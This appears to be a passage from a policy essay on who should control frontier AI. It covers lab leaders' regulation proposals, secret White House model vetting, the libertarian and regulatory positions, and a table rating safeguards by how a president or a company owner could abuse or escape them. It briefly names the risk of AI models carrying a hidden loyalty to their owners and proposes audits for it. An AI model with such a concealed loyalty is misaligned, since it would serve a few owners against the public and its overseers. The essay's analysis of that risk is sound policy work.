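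Pachocki had been more definite in September, when he wanted mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. But OpenAI's leaders have also funded opposition to such rules. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that a campaigner for AI safety called the policy ideas OpenAI published in April a real improvement, but pointed to its executives' role in the super PAC Leading the Future. Brockman could make the November proposal more convincing by asking the super PAC to support an enforceable version.

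Even a well-enforced limit would only partly reduce the danger of a coup. It would stop one laboratory from getting far ahead of the others, which would make exclusive access less valuable. But it would not restrict who may use a model below the limit, or prevent that model from having a hidden loyalty.

### Who should hold the power?

Strong state control of AI can serve an authoritarian government, while weak control leaves power with the owners. In 2026 the American government moved towards strong control while describing its policy as weak control. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance, at the accord's launch, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But a June order had already led to a system for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly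 release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would show the vetting criteria only to selected companies. The criteria were still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement de facto licensing.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Suppose two companies submit similar models, and the one whose chief executive has criticised the president waits six months longer for an answer. If the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether safety concerns caused the delay. With published tests, a deadline and a right to go to court, the company could show that it had passed.

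Libertarians would avoid the problem by giving the state no such power. They would rely on competition between companies and on models that anyone can download, and would limit what officials may do with AI. They are right that whoever wins the next election could use a licensing office for their own ends. But competition did not give the Pentagon an alternative rocket, and few companies can afford to train a leading model. Downloadable models also give attackers the same tools as defenders.

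Supporters of regulation reply that private power needs a public check. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that AI is moving power from governments to companies, and that most states hesitate to regulate because they fear losing an advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. He concedes that some authoritarian governments co-opt technology companies instead. Amodei wants an agency modelled on the one that certifies aircraft. It could block a model only for the four dangers he lists, and it would have safeguards against political favouritism. Another reason conservatives are suspicious of him, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, is that he is asking the government to impose his own rules on his competitors. Critics could test that suspicion by checking whether the rules burden Anthropic as much as they burden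 its rivals.

Pettit's idea of domination, or unaccountable power over others, helps compare these answers because it applies to both presidents and company owners. Hamilton adds that people stay free when they have what Pettit calls "antipower", a way to hold the powerful to account. A good rule therefore gives antipower to people outside both the government and the company. It should also seem acceptable to readers even if they imagine their least favourite politician in charge of it.

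| Measure | How a president could abuse it | How an owner could escape it | Safe under either party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming donors and final payees | Target donors to the other side | Give through people who hide the source | Mostly, with a high threshold |
| No waivers for officials with large stakes | Little scope | Move assets to relatives | Yes |
| Second suppliers and notice before a shut-off | Steer the second contract to a friend | Price rivals out of the market | Yes, with open bidding |
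| Whistleblower protection | Ignore reports about allies | Threaten lawsuits over secrets | Yes, if courts and Congress can receive reports |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Send loyal auditors | Withhold training records | Only with several independent auditors |
| Power to block a model | Punish critics and reward donors | Lobby the agency or hire its staff | Only with public tests and court review |
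| Voluntary capability limits | Press companies in private | Leave the agreement | No |

Limits on the government's own use of AI are also safe measures, and both sides of the argument can support them. Amodei wants to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed a bill to do much of this in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, with libertarian Republicans and progressive Democrats voting together. The Senate never took it up. The best objection, from intelligence officials, was that foreign spies and private companies could still buy the same data, though neither can use it to arrest or deport people.

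Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*), but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. Politicians rarely limit a power they expect to hold themselves. Congress could make limits easier to accept by passing them now, while neither party knows who the next president will be, and having them take effect on that president's first day.
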